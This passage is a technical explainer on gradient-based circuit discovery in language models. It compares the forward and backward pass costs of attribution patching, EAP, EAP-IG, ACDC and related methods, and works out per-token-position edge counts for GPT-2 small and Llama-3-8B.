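# Token positions and compute budgets in gradient-based circuit discovery

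## Circuits, patching and the gradient estimate

Circuit discovery is a set of methods for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained models. In language models, the behaviour is usually a narrow task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The result is a *circuit*, a small subgraph of the model's computation that is enough to reproduce that behaviour.

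Researchers mapped the first circuits in language models by hand, with long series of experiments on individual components. Gradient-based methods replace most of those experiments with one calculation, which scores every component or connection after a few runs of the model. The calculation can give a component one score for the whole prompt or a separate score at each *token position*, the place of a token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. Separate scores show where in the prompt a component matters, but a prompt of T tokens produces T times as many scores.

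### A transformer as a graph

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, turn each token of the prompt into a vector and keep one running vector per position, called the *residual stream*. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers have tried most circuit methods, this vector has 768 entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the model's layers as components that read the stream, compute an output vector and write it back by adding it to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's original vector plus the sum of all earlier outputs at that position.

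The components are of two kinds. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position and has no access to the others. An attention head moves information between positions. At position t it computes a query vector from the stream at t, and a key vector and a value vector from the stream at every position i up to t. Comparing the query with the keys gives a set of weights a_ti that add up to one. The head then adds to the stream at t the output

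o_t = W_O Σ a_ti v_i, summed over i ≤ t,

where v_i is the value vector from position i and W_O is a matrix of learned weights. Normalisation steps, like MLPs, act on each position separately. Attention is thus the only operation that carries information from one position to another, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, point out. They note an exception for hybrid models, in which state-space layers (a kind of recurrent layer) also move information along the prompt.

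This description turns the model into a graph. A *node* is a unit that gets a score: an attention head, an MLP layer or, at a finer grain, a single neuron. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, which makes 144 head nodes and 12 MLP nodes. An *edge* is a direct connection from the output of one node to the input of a later node. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a node's output reaches every later node directly, so there are far more edges than nodes. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating the query, key and value inputs of each head as separate endpoints.

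None of these counts includes token positions. If we treat positions separately, each node has a copy at every position, so the 156 heads and MLPs become 2,184 nodes on a 14-token prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) treats whether to separate positions as one of the decisions a researcher makes before the search begins, along with the choice between heads and neurons.

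### Two tasks and their prompt pairs

A circuit search starts from a *clean prompt*, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a *corrupted prompt*, a minimally changed version on which it does not. It also needs a *metric* M, a single number computed from the model's output that measures the behaviour. Two tasks recur throughout the literature.

The first task is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The metric is the *logit difference*, which is the model's raw output score (logit) for "Mary" minus its score for "John". GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scores the correct name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov corrupt the prompt by replacing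 the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

The second task, Greater-Than, comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), which uses it to study simple arithmetic. A clean prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and any two-digit ending above 41 is valid. The corrupted prompt replaces 1741 with 1701, so nearly every ending is valid and the prompt no longer favours late years. The metric here is the total probability of valid endings minus the total probability of invalid ones. GPT-2 small averages 81.7% on it.

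In each pair, the two prompts have the same length and differ in exactly one token, so position t in one corresponds to position t in the other. In the IOI pair, the differing token is at position 10 of 14, counting the comma as a token and leaving out the start-of-text token that some software adds. A position in these models receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so every activation at positions 1 to 9 is identical on the two prompts. Patching a node there has no effect, and only differences at the last five positions can contribute to a score.

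### Patching one activation at a time

*Activation patching* measures a node's importance by replacing its output. The researcher first runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt but overwrites the chosen node's output with the stored value. The later layers recompute from there, and the change in M is that node's effect.

Patching an edge from u to v is a narrower intervention. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes it as subtracting u's current output from the input of v and adding the output that u had on the corrupted prompt. Every other node that reads from u still receives the uncorrupted output. To test a finished circuit, one corrupts every edge outside it in the same way and measures how much of the metric remains. *Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit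 alone reproduces the full model's behaviour when those edges are corrupted. The circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien found by hand for Greater-Than kept 89.5% of the model's probability difference.

Activation patching takes a lot of compute. Each intervention changes everything computed after it, so each node or edge needs its own forward pass (a complete run of the model from input to output). Testing all the edges in GPT-2 small on one prompt pair takes 32,491 forward passes. Conmy and colleagues automated the procedure in an algorithm called ACDC, which works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. On the Greater-Than task it kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. But ACDC still runs the model once for every edge it tests.

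Splitting nodes by position multiplies the number of nodes to test. Counting each neuron once per position, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, find 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Without positions there would be about 2.6 million, which is still far too many to test each in a separate run.

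### The first-order estimate

*Attribution patching* replaces the separate runs with a linear approximation. Take one node, with output z on the clean prompt and z* on the corrupted one. Let f(a) be the value of the metric when the model runs on the clean prompt with that node's output set to a. Activation patching measures f(z*) − f(z) exactly. A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

f(z*) = f(z) + (z* − z)ᵀ ∇f(z) + R,

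where ∇f(z) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the node's output and R holds all terms of second and higher order in z* − z. Dropping R leaves

f(z*) − f(z) ≈ (z* − z)ᵀ ∇f(z).

The right-hand side is the dot product of the change in the activation and the gradient, and neither requires a run specific to this node. One forward pass on each prompt gives z and z* for all nodes. One backward pass, from the metric to the input, computes the gradient at every intermediate activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore yield an estimate for every node in the model.

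The method comes from Nanda's blog post *Attribution Patching*, which grew out of a project at the AI company Anthropic and which later papers date to 2022 or 2023. Kramár and colleagues trace the underlying expansion to work from 2016 and 2017. Nanda put clean activations into the corrupted run, the reverse of the direction above. The algebra is the same with the two runs swapped, but the question changes from which activations are necessary for the behaviour to which are sufficient to restore it.

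The estimate's accuracy depends on R, which can be large. In Nanda's tests on IOI, the approximation was good for the outputs of individual heads but bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer, where the patch changes a great deal at once. The estimate can also fail when attention weights are near zero or one. The gradient is close to zero there, so the estimate can miss the effect of a large step to the corrupted value. Nanda therefore recommended using the method to generate hypotheses and more rigorous techniques to confirm them.

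### From nodes to edges

The input of a node v is a sum of earlier outputs, one of which is the output of u. Patching the edge e = (u, v) shifts that sum by z*_u − z_u and leaves the other terms alone. The derivative of the metric with respect to one term of a sum equals its derivative with respect to the whole sum, so the gradient at the input of v serves for every edge that ends at v. The estimated effect of the edge is

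g(e) = (z*_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v M,

where ∇_v M is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of v. One detail matters in practice. Many nodes read the same residual stream, and ∇_v M must include only the influence that passes through v. Nanda suggests picturing a private copy of the stream which v alone reads, and taking the gradient at that copy.

Nanda's post already included this formula as a way to speed up patching paths between pairs of components. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) turned it into a complete algorithm, *edge attribution patching* (EAP), which scores all edges, ranks them by absolute score and keeps the top k. They judged it by how well it recovered circuits that people had already worked out. EAP beat ACDC on IOI and Greater-Than, but the best version of ACDC did better on a third task, completing Python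 documentation strings.

EAP succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. On the documentation task, Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with exact patching and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice the true effects. Rough scores can evidently still separate important edges from the thousands that do almost nothing, but a single EAP score is a poor measure of an edge's effect.

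### One edge at two positions

A small example with invented numbers shows where token positions enter the calculation. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions instead of 768, the prompt has two tokens, and an edge runs from a head u to a later MLP layer v.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean output z_u | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Corrupted output z*_u | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Difference z*_u − z_u | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
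| Gradient ∇_v M | (0.5, −1) | (−1, −0.25) |
| Dot product | 2 | −1.5 |

At position 1 the dot product is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, so corrupting the edge there should raise the metric by about 2. At position 2 it is 1 × (−1) + 2 × (−0.25) = −1.5, so corrupting the edge there should lower the metric by about 1.5.

The researcher can now keep the two numbers as *per-position scores* or add them into a single *position-summed score* of 0.5. To first order, the sum estimates the effect of corrupting the edge at both positions at once. But a researcher who keeps only the sum can't tell that the edge has two sizeable effects in opposite directions, or recover their values.

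Most software sums scores over token positions. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, for example, multiply activation differences by gradients entry by entry, sum the products over both the length of the prompt and the width of the stream, and average over the prompts in the batch. Summing over the width alone would have left one score per position. Circuits made by hand often kept positions separate. Wang and colleagues defined the nodes of the IOI circuit as pairs of a head and a token position, and their 26 heads amount to 1.1% of all such pairs. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that the automatic methods that followed commonly dropped the distinction between positions.

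Haklay and colleagues also point out that the EAP formula holds only when u and v sit at the same position. In the example, the MLP at positions 1 and 2 reads the head's output from the stream at that same position. Attention heads carry information between positions, and this enters an EAP score only through the gradient. If v is a head and the edge feeds its value vector at position 4, the gradient there adds up the influence of that vector on every later position that attends to position 4. A per-position score therefore shows where information enters a head, but not where the head sends it. Haklay and colleagues extended the method to score those connections between positions too, and called it *position-aware edge attribution patching* (PEAP).

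### The usual description of the cost

According to Nanda's post, attribution patching requires "two forward passes and one backward pass". Syed et al. and Kramár et al. repeat this description almost word for word, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, still gives it. One forward pass runs on the corrupted prompt, and the other forward pass and the backward pass run on the clean one.

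Nanda also calculated the speedup for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model with 48 layers and 1,200 heads. Patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. The total is equivalent to about four forward passes, a 30,000-fold speedup. Patching each head at all positions together would take only 1,200 forward passes, so the speedup would be 100 times smaller, or 300-fold.

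The description correctly counts the passes for plain EAP on one prompt pair, and the count is the same whether one sums the dot products or keeps them separate. However, it leaves out the arithmetic after the passes. Nanda could treat that arithmetic as negligible because it was linear in the number of activations, but EAP computes a dot product for every pair of connected nodes, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. The description also omits the memory needed to hold the activations, gradients and scores. And it does not cover variants such as the one Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed, which averages gradients over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean prompt and needs additional passes for each input.

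## How many forward and backward passes the methods need

Scoring a node at every position takes no more passes than scoring it once for the whole prompt, because each gradient has the same shape as its activation. On a 14-token prompt, an attention head in GPT-2 small adds 14 vectors of 768 numbers to the residual stream, and the backward pass returns a gradient of the same size for each vector. A program that reports only position-summed scores has therefore already done nearly all the computation needed for per-position scores.

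### Keeping the length axis

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the calculation after the passes as a single line of PyTorch code, then sums over positions. Leaving out that sum produces per-position scores.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso made this change for edges in Mamba-370m, a 48-layer recurrent model that moves information along the prompt with convolutions and state-space layers instead of attention. They dropped the sum over token positions but kept the sum over residual stream entries, so their *positional EAP* gives one score for each edge at each position.

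The nodes are the embedding, the 48 layers and the output. Every pair of nodes forms an edge, which gives 1,225 edges. Positional EAP scores each edge at every token position, so on a 20-token prompt the same passes yield 24,500 scores. These finer scores helped show where layer 39, which other experiments had already identified as a bottleneck for the IOI task, contributes to the task. The circuit that positional EAP selected included edges out of layer 39 at many positions, but those before the last token had very low scores. Removing all of these earlier-position edges by hand lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. Layer 39 therefore makes almost all of its contribution at the final position, which a single score per edge could not have shown.

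### Operations in a pass

To compare the methods' compute, we need the number of arithmetic operations in each kind of pass. In a forward pass, nearly every parameter is a weight in a matrix that multiplies a vector at each position. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with P parameters needs about 2PT operations for a prompt of T tokens. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, so a forward pass on 14 tokens takes about 3.5 billion operations.

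A backward pass can contain two calculations of this size. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, and g is the gradient of the metric with respect to y. Backpropagation computes Wᵀg, the gradient with respect to the layer's input, to continue to earlier layers. Training also computes g xᵀ, the gradient with respect to the weights, to update them. Each product takes about 2PT operations over the whole model. Attribution patching never changes the weights, so it can skip g xᵀ.

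Without weight gradients, two forward passes and one backward pass take about 6PT operations, or 10.4 billion in the GPT-2 small example. Computing weight gradients raises the total to 8PT, or 13.9 billion, which matches Nanda's figure of four forward passes. In PyTorch, users can turn off weight gradients by marking the parameters as not requiring gradients. They must then mark the embeddings as requiring gradients, because otherwise PyTorch records no operations to differentiate.

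The 2PT rule leaves out the part of attention that grows with the square of the prompt length. Comparing queries with keys and taking the weighted sum of values both multiply activations by other activations, not by parameters. With a residual stream of width d, these two steps add about 4T²d operations per layer, against 24Td² for the weights of a GPT-2 layer. The ratio is T/(6d), which for GPT-2 small is 0.3% at 14 tokens and 22% at 1,024 tokens, the longest prompt the model accepts. Switching off weight gradients does not reduce this computation, since both factors are activations that need gradients.

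For short prompts, a backward pass without weight gradients takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so the totals below count it as one forward pass.

### One run for every candidate

Exact methods need more passes when positions are separate. Activation patching needs one run on each of the two prompts and then one run per node. For the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, that makes 158 forward passes if each patch covers all positions at once, and 2,186 if each patch covers one position of a 14-token prompt. On the IOI pair, skipping the nine positions before the changed name, where the two prompts have identical activations, reduces the total to 782.

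ACDC tests edges instead of nodes. The algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published tests each edge once, using one forward pass per edge. Syed and colleagues write that the number of forward passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes, but this does not match the published algorithm.

In a graph where every node connects to every later node, n nodes have n(n − 1)/2 edges. The number of passes therefore grows quadratically, roughly quadrupling when the number of nodes doubles. Testing every possible subset of edges would make it grow exponentially, but ACDC avoids this by testing edges one at a time. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also count one pass per edge, and *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) likewise ties ACDC's scalability to the number of edges it evaluates.

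With 32,491 edges to test and one run on each prompt, ACDC still takes about 113 trillion operations on one 14-token pair in GPT-2 small, about 10,800 times as many as attribution patching. Giving each edge a copy at every position would raise the number of tests to 454,874, not counting connections between positions.

ACDC's extra passes let it test each edge in the graph that remains after earlier deletions, whereas EAP scores each edge separately in the intact model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC with EAP-IG, the variant of EAP that averages gradients over several inputs, at equal circuit sizes. In models with more than 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%. According to the paper, keeping the k highest-scoring edges can produce disconnected pieces that don't work as a circuit.

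A better selection rule can fix part of this problem without more gradient passes. Hanna and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the output, adding only edges that lead to a node already in it. Every node then has a path to the output, but some may still have no path from the input. On subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"), plain EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges had so many of these nodes that nothing remained after pruning. That task needed better scores, which several methods use extra passes to compute.

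### Averaging the gradient along a path

EAP can miss an important edge when the metric is flat at the clean prompt, because it takes its gradient only there. EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, addresses this with *integrated gradients*, an older technique that averages the gradient along a straight path between two inputs. Let x and x* be the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the vectors that enter the first layer. The score of an edge from u to v is

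g_IG(e) = (z*_u − z_u)ᵀ (1/m) Σ ∇_v M(x* + (k/m)(x − x*)), summed over k = 1, …, m.

Each of the m mixed inputs needs a forward and a backward pass. The last one, k = m, is the clean prompt, so it also supplies the clean activations. One more forward pass on the corrupted prompt brings the total to m + 1 forward and m backward passes. With m = 1, the method reduces to EAP. With m = 5, the value Hanna and colleagues chose, it takes the equivalent of 11 forward passes, compared with three for EAP. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that EAP took 1.6 seconds and EAP-IG 4.9 seconds on 100 examples in GPT-2 small.

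A few steps are enough. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 on three tasks. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on Greater-Than, but every larger number they tried gave similar, high faithfulness. Compared with EAP, five steps raised faithfulness by about 0.1 for small Greater-Than circuits, on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. On a task that involves naming a capital city's country, the gain was at least 0.2 at every circuit size. On IOI the two methods differed little, and both levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching passed 0.8.

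EAP-IG's individual scores had only slightly smaller errors on average than EAP's, relative to exact patching, but EAP-IG matched exact patching better on which 50 or so edges matter most. It also works with metrics for which EAP fails completely, such as the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those on the clean prompt. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero at the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

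Hanna and colleagues got nearly as good results with even less compute by averaging just two gradients, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt. EAP already runs both forward passes, so this adds only one backward pass. Five-step EAP-IG beat this method on only one of six tasks, subject–verb agreement. When compute is limited, the second backward pass seems to offer the most improvement per unit of compute of all the additions here.

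Published versions of EAP-IG place their points differently. The formula in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* includes the fully corrupted input and leaves out the clean one, so its one-step version is no longer EAP. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoint of each interval, so the error of the average shrinks with 1/m² instead of 1/m. This takes the same number of gradients but requires a separate forward pass for the clean activations.

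### Interpolating activations instead of inputs

EAP-IG mixes the two prompts only at the input, and the model computes everything after that. One can instead mix a node's own clean and corrupted outputs, which is closer to what activation patching measures. But mixing an early node's output changes the inputs of all later nodes, so one run can't cover the whole network. According to Hanna and colleagues, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) goes through the model one sublayer at a time, with m passes for the embeddings and m more for each attention block, each MLP and each point in the residual stream after an MLP.

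A model with L layers has 3L + 1 such groups. For GPT-2 small and five steps, this means 185 forward and 185 backward passes, while EAP-IG needs six forward and five backward. Hanna and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well. They also tested a shortcut from the AutoCircuit library that mixes the outputs of all nodes at once and needs only m steps. It did worse than EAP-IG on every task except IOI.

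The version that needs the most passes interpolates one head at a time. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and that a whole task would take about 25 days on one GPU. With enough steps, the average converges on the exact effect of patching the head. Activation patching measures that effect with one forward pass per head, so this version is useful mainly as a benchmark for other estimates.

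### Removing cancellation

A node can affect the metric directly and indirectly, through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.8, for a true total of 0.2. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect effect by 20%, giving −0.96 instead of −0.8, the estimated total is 0.04, a fifth of the true value.

*GradDrop*, from Kramár and colleagues, counters such cancellations. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, setting to zero the gradient that flows through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. Each repetition gives an estimate for every node, and GradDrop averages the absolute values of these estimates so that opposite signs no longer cancel.

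All the repetitions use the same forward pass, so they add L backward passes. Dropping layer ℓ does not change any gradient above it, so each backward pass can reuse those gradients and restart at layer ℓ, covering only the fraction ℓ/L of the network. Over all layers, these fractions add up to (L + 1)/2 backward passes, or 6.5 for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small.

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on single MLP neurons in the open model Pythia-12B. It moved the most seriously underrated neurons much closer to their true ranks. The direct effect was 5.35 times the total effect for one of these neurons and 12.2 times for another, as one would expect if a large indirect effect cancelled most of the direct effect. GradDrop is most useful for studying a single prompt. Its benefit shrinks when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because a cancellation on one pair often does not occur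 on the next.

### Changing the backward rules

Relevance patching improves the estimate without any additional pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the dot product of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, a method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. In a transformer, this mostly means treating certain quantities as constants during the backward pass, including the attention weights, the scale factor in each normalisation step and part of each activation function. The backward pass then runs through a network that is closer to linear, and its results are less noisy.

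Relevance patching helps most where attribution patching is least accurate. On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 Large, it raised the correlation between estimated and exact effects of MLP outputs from 0.006 to 0.956. Gains for attention outputs were smaller. On subject–verb agreement in a 70-million-parameter model, relevance patching also found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

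The method also requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture, and these rules discard some information. Because the rules hold attention weights constant, no signal flows back through the queries and keys that determine those weights. An edge into a query or key therefore scores zero, even if it determines where a head attends.

### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang go back to the Taylor expansion and keep its next term. Let δ = z* − z be the change in a head's output, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that output. The corrected estimate is

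f(z*) − f(z) ≈ δᵀ∇f(z) + ½ δᵀHδ.

Calculating H in full would take far too much compute, but the formula needs only the product Hδ. To get it, one runs a backward pass for the gradient, takes the dot product of the gradient with δ, and differentiates the result in a second backward pass. If δ is large, one can divide the change into K equal steps and apply the correction at each. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for a single step and 2K for K steps, compared with one for attribution patching.

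They measure the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this error was 18.1% for attribution patching, 12.0% after a single-step correction and 3.0% after a five-step correction. On the same task in the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, the single-step correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, because the change in activation was too large for the expansion to be accurate. Five steps reduced it to 18.0%.

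The compute needed for the correction depends on what "per head" means. If every head needs its own second backward pass, correcting the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes at least as much compute as patching them exactly. Zhang and Wang also describe a version that needs only two backward passes for all heads together. For the small Pythia model, they report 0.8 seconds per prompt for attribution patching and 2.2 seconds with the correction, which fits this version. But the shared pass multiplies H by the changes in all heads at once. For heads i and j, the result therefore includes the cross term δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j, which describes how the two heads interact when both change and is absent when only one head is patched.

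The same problem arises between positions. For a head whose output changes by δ₁ at position 1 and δ₂ at position 2, the second-order term is

½ δ₁ᵀH₁₁δ₁ + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂ + ½ δ₂ᵀH₂₂δ₂.

The middle term depends on both positions. First-order scores add up over positions, so one pass gives all of them, but each position's exact second-order score requires its own second backward pass.

Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the heads whose second-order term is large compared with the first-order estimate. In their experiment on GPT-2 small, this achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. But deciding whether a head needs the correction already requires computing δᵀHδ, which is the compute-intensive part. The saving is therefore clearest for the multi-step version, where one step can identify the heads that need K steps.

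### The counts side by side

The table gives the number of passes each method needs for one prompt pair. N is the number of nodes, E the number of edges, L the number of layers, m the number of interpolation steps and K the number of steps in the second-order correction. The totals are for the 14-token example in GPT-2 small, with a backward pass counted as one forward pass.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total in GPT-2 small | Extra passes for separate positions |
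|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | N + 2 | 0 | 158 | One run per node and position: 2,186 in total |
| ACDC | E + 2 | 0 | 32,493 | At least T times as many tests |
| Attribution patching, EAP | 2 | 1 | 3 | None |
| Relevance patching | 2 | 1 | 3 | None |
| Average of clean and corrupted gradients | 2 | 2 | 4 | None |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | m + 1 | m | 11 (m = 5) | None |
| Integrated gradients, interpolating activations by sublayer | About m(3L + 1) | About m(3L + 1) | About 370 (m = 5) | None |
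| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 2 | 1 + L, or 1 + (L + 1)/2 | 15, or 9.5 | None |
| Second-order correction, separately for each head | K per head | 2K per head | 432 (144 heads, K = 1) | A separate correction for each position |

The last total comes from repeating every pass for each head. With K = 1, all heads can share the two forward passes and the first backward pass, which lowers the total to about 147 passes. Exact patching of the same 144 heads takes 146 passes.

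Each count is for one prompt pair, so the total for a dataset is that count multiplied by the number of pairs. Running pairs in a batch saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. Each pair's scores stay separate because no information flows between the prompts in a batch, so one backward pass from the sum of their metrics gives each prompt its own gradient.

### Graphs with many targets

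The gradient methods above need few passes because they all measure effects on a single number, the metric. Some graphs instead show how strongly one component affects another, which is common in work on *sparse features*. An auxiliary network extracts these features from a model's activations, expressing each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. The features are often easier to interpret than neurons.

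Let a_{v,t} be the activation of feature v at position t. Computing an edge from feature u at position s to this target requires the derivative ∂a_{v,t}/∂a_{u,s}. One backward pass from a_{v,t} gives this derivative for every earlier feature u and every position s. Each target requires a separate backward pass.

Distinguishing positions at the source of an edge therefore takes no extra passes, but each position at the target needs its own backward pass. A single backward pass from the sum of a_{v,t} over all t would give only each source position's total effect on v, not how that effect is divided among the target positions.

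EAP avoids the problem because its edges are simple additions, so the derivative between the two ends of an edge is known in advance. Features at different positions are not connected this simply, since one may influence another through several attention heads.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced *attribution graphs*, in which each node is a feature active at one position. The method holds attention weights and normalisation factors constant, which makes direct effects between features linear, and then runs a backward pass from each target to collect the effects of all earlier features. The open-source library circuit-tracer lets the user limit the number of feature nodes. It also processes many targets in one batch, which shortens the running time but doesn't reduce the computation per target.

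Suppose a researcher keeps 50 features at each position of a 14-token prompt. The graph then has 700 feature nodes and needs a backward pass for each, plus one for each output token it explains. If the 700 nodes are copies of only 200 different features, summing over target positions would reduce the 700 passes to 200. Each pass covers only the layers below its target, so if the targets are spread evenly over the layers, the total computation is about half that of the same number of full backward passes.

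Screening the nodes first can reduce the number of targets much further. An ordinary attribution pass scores every feature at every position for its effect on the metric, and only features that meet a threshold need their own backward passes. In the 70-million-parameter model that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues studied, about 100 features accounted for most of the performance on subject–verb agreement, while explaining half of it took roughly 1,500 neurons.

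## Counting and scoring edges at every position

EAP takes three passes whether or not it treats positions separately, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) still describes it as taking a small constant number of passes. But the arithmetic after these passes grows with the number of edges.

### Edges at one position

At one token position, the graph of GPT-2 small has 158 nodes: the token's embedding, 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs and the output logits. Every node can read from every earlier one, so the number of edges into an input equals the number of nodes before it. Layer ℓ, numbered from 0 to 11, has 1 + 13ℓ nodes before it: the embedding, plus 12 heads and one MLP from each earlier layer.

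- **Attention heads.** Each layer has 12 heads with separate query, key and value inputs, which makes 36 inputs with 1 + 13ℓ edges each. Over all layers, this gives 36 × 870 = 31,320 edges.
- **MLPs.** Each MLP also reads from the 12 heads in its own layer, so it receives 13 + 13ℓ edges. Over all layers, this gives 1,014 edges.
- **Output.** The logits read from all 157 other nodes.

The total is 32,491 edges, matching the figure from Hanna and colleagues. Conmy and colleagues round it to 32,000. About 96% of the edges end at an attention head.

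The same steps work for Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. It has 1,574,400 edges into heads, 17,424 into MLPs and 1,057 into the output, or 1,592,881 in total. It has about seven times as many heads as GPT-2 small but 49 times as many edges, because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of heads.

### Edges at T positions

With positions kept apart, each of these edges has a copy at every position, so GPT-2 small has 32,491T of them. PEAP adds attention edges, which connect positions. Haklay and colleagues link each head at position t to the same head at every position t′ ≤ t by three edges, one each for the value, the key and the query. A prompt of T tokens has T(T + 1)/2 such pairs of positions. For 144 heads, this gives 144 × 3 × T(T + 1)/2 = 216T(T + 1) attention edges. The full counts are therefore

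E(T) = 32,491T + 216T(T + 1) for GPT-2 small,

E(T) = 1,592,881T + 1,536T(T + 1) for Llama-3-8B.

| | 14 tokens | 150 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, edges within a position | 454,874 | 4.9 million | 33 million |
| GPT-2 small, attention edges | 45,360 | 4.9 million | 227 million |
| Llama-3-8B, edges within a position | 22.3 million | 239 million | 1.63 billion |
| Llama-3-8B, attention edges | 322,560 | 35 million | 1.61 billion |

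Attention edges are a small part of the graph on short prompts, but they become the majority at 150 tokens in GPT-2 small and at 1,037 tokens in Llama-3-8B. In transformers generally, this length is close to the model's total number of heads, which is 144 in GPT-2 small and 1,024 in Llama-3-8B. Ignoring MLPs, a model with L layers of H heads has roughly 1.5H²L² edges at each position. A prompt of T tokens therefore has roughly 1.5H²L²T of these edges and about 1.5HLT² attention edges, and the two totals are equal when T ≈ HL.

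Many of these edges may have a score of exactly zero. In the 14-token IOI pair with one changed name, activations differ only at the last five positions, so at most 175,415 of the 500,234 edges can have a non-zero score, and a program can skip the rest. Haklay and colleagues replace all three names in their corrupted IOI prompts, so activations differ from the second token onwards and a program can skip almost no positions.

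### Checking the formulas against published counts

The two formulas follow from Haklay and colleagues' description of the graph. They also list the average number of edges for each of their datasets. Their prompts vary in length, so solving E(T) for T gives the average length implied by each published count. This length should be realistic for the dataset.

| Dataset | Model | Average number of edges | Implied length |
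|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, recipient named first | GPT-2 small | 593,474 | 16.4 tokens |
| IOI, recipient named first | Llama-3-8B | 25,746,710 | 15.9 tokens |
| Winobias, first version | Llama-3-8B | 33,769,271 | 20.8 tokens |

All three lengths are realistic. The IOI prompts come from 15 templates that are 14 to about 20 tokens long. The two models' averages can differ because the models split text differently and because each model's dataset keeps only the prompts it completes correctly. Winobias tests for gender bias in how a model interprets pronouns, and the example prompt in the paper has 21 tokens.

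The Llama-3-8B figures also show that the published edge count treats every head as having its own key and value, even though groups of four heads in this model share one key vector and one value vector. Counting each shared vector once would give 805,681 edges per position. The published IOI average would then imply prompts of about 30 tokens, which is far too long.

Greater-Than should give the most exact check, because all its prompts have 12 tokens. But both the preprint and the published paper print the count as "423,59.0", which is missing a digit. The formula gives 423,588. If the missing digit is an 8 before the 9, the intended count was 423,589, one more than the formula gives.

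One passage in the paper describes attention edges as leading only to later positions, but another includes t′ = t. Leaving out t′ = t would give 418,404 edges, which differs from the published count within the first three digits, so the published count must include it.

### The same multiplications, with or without positions

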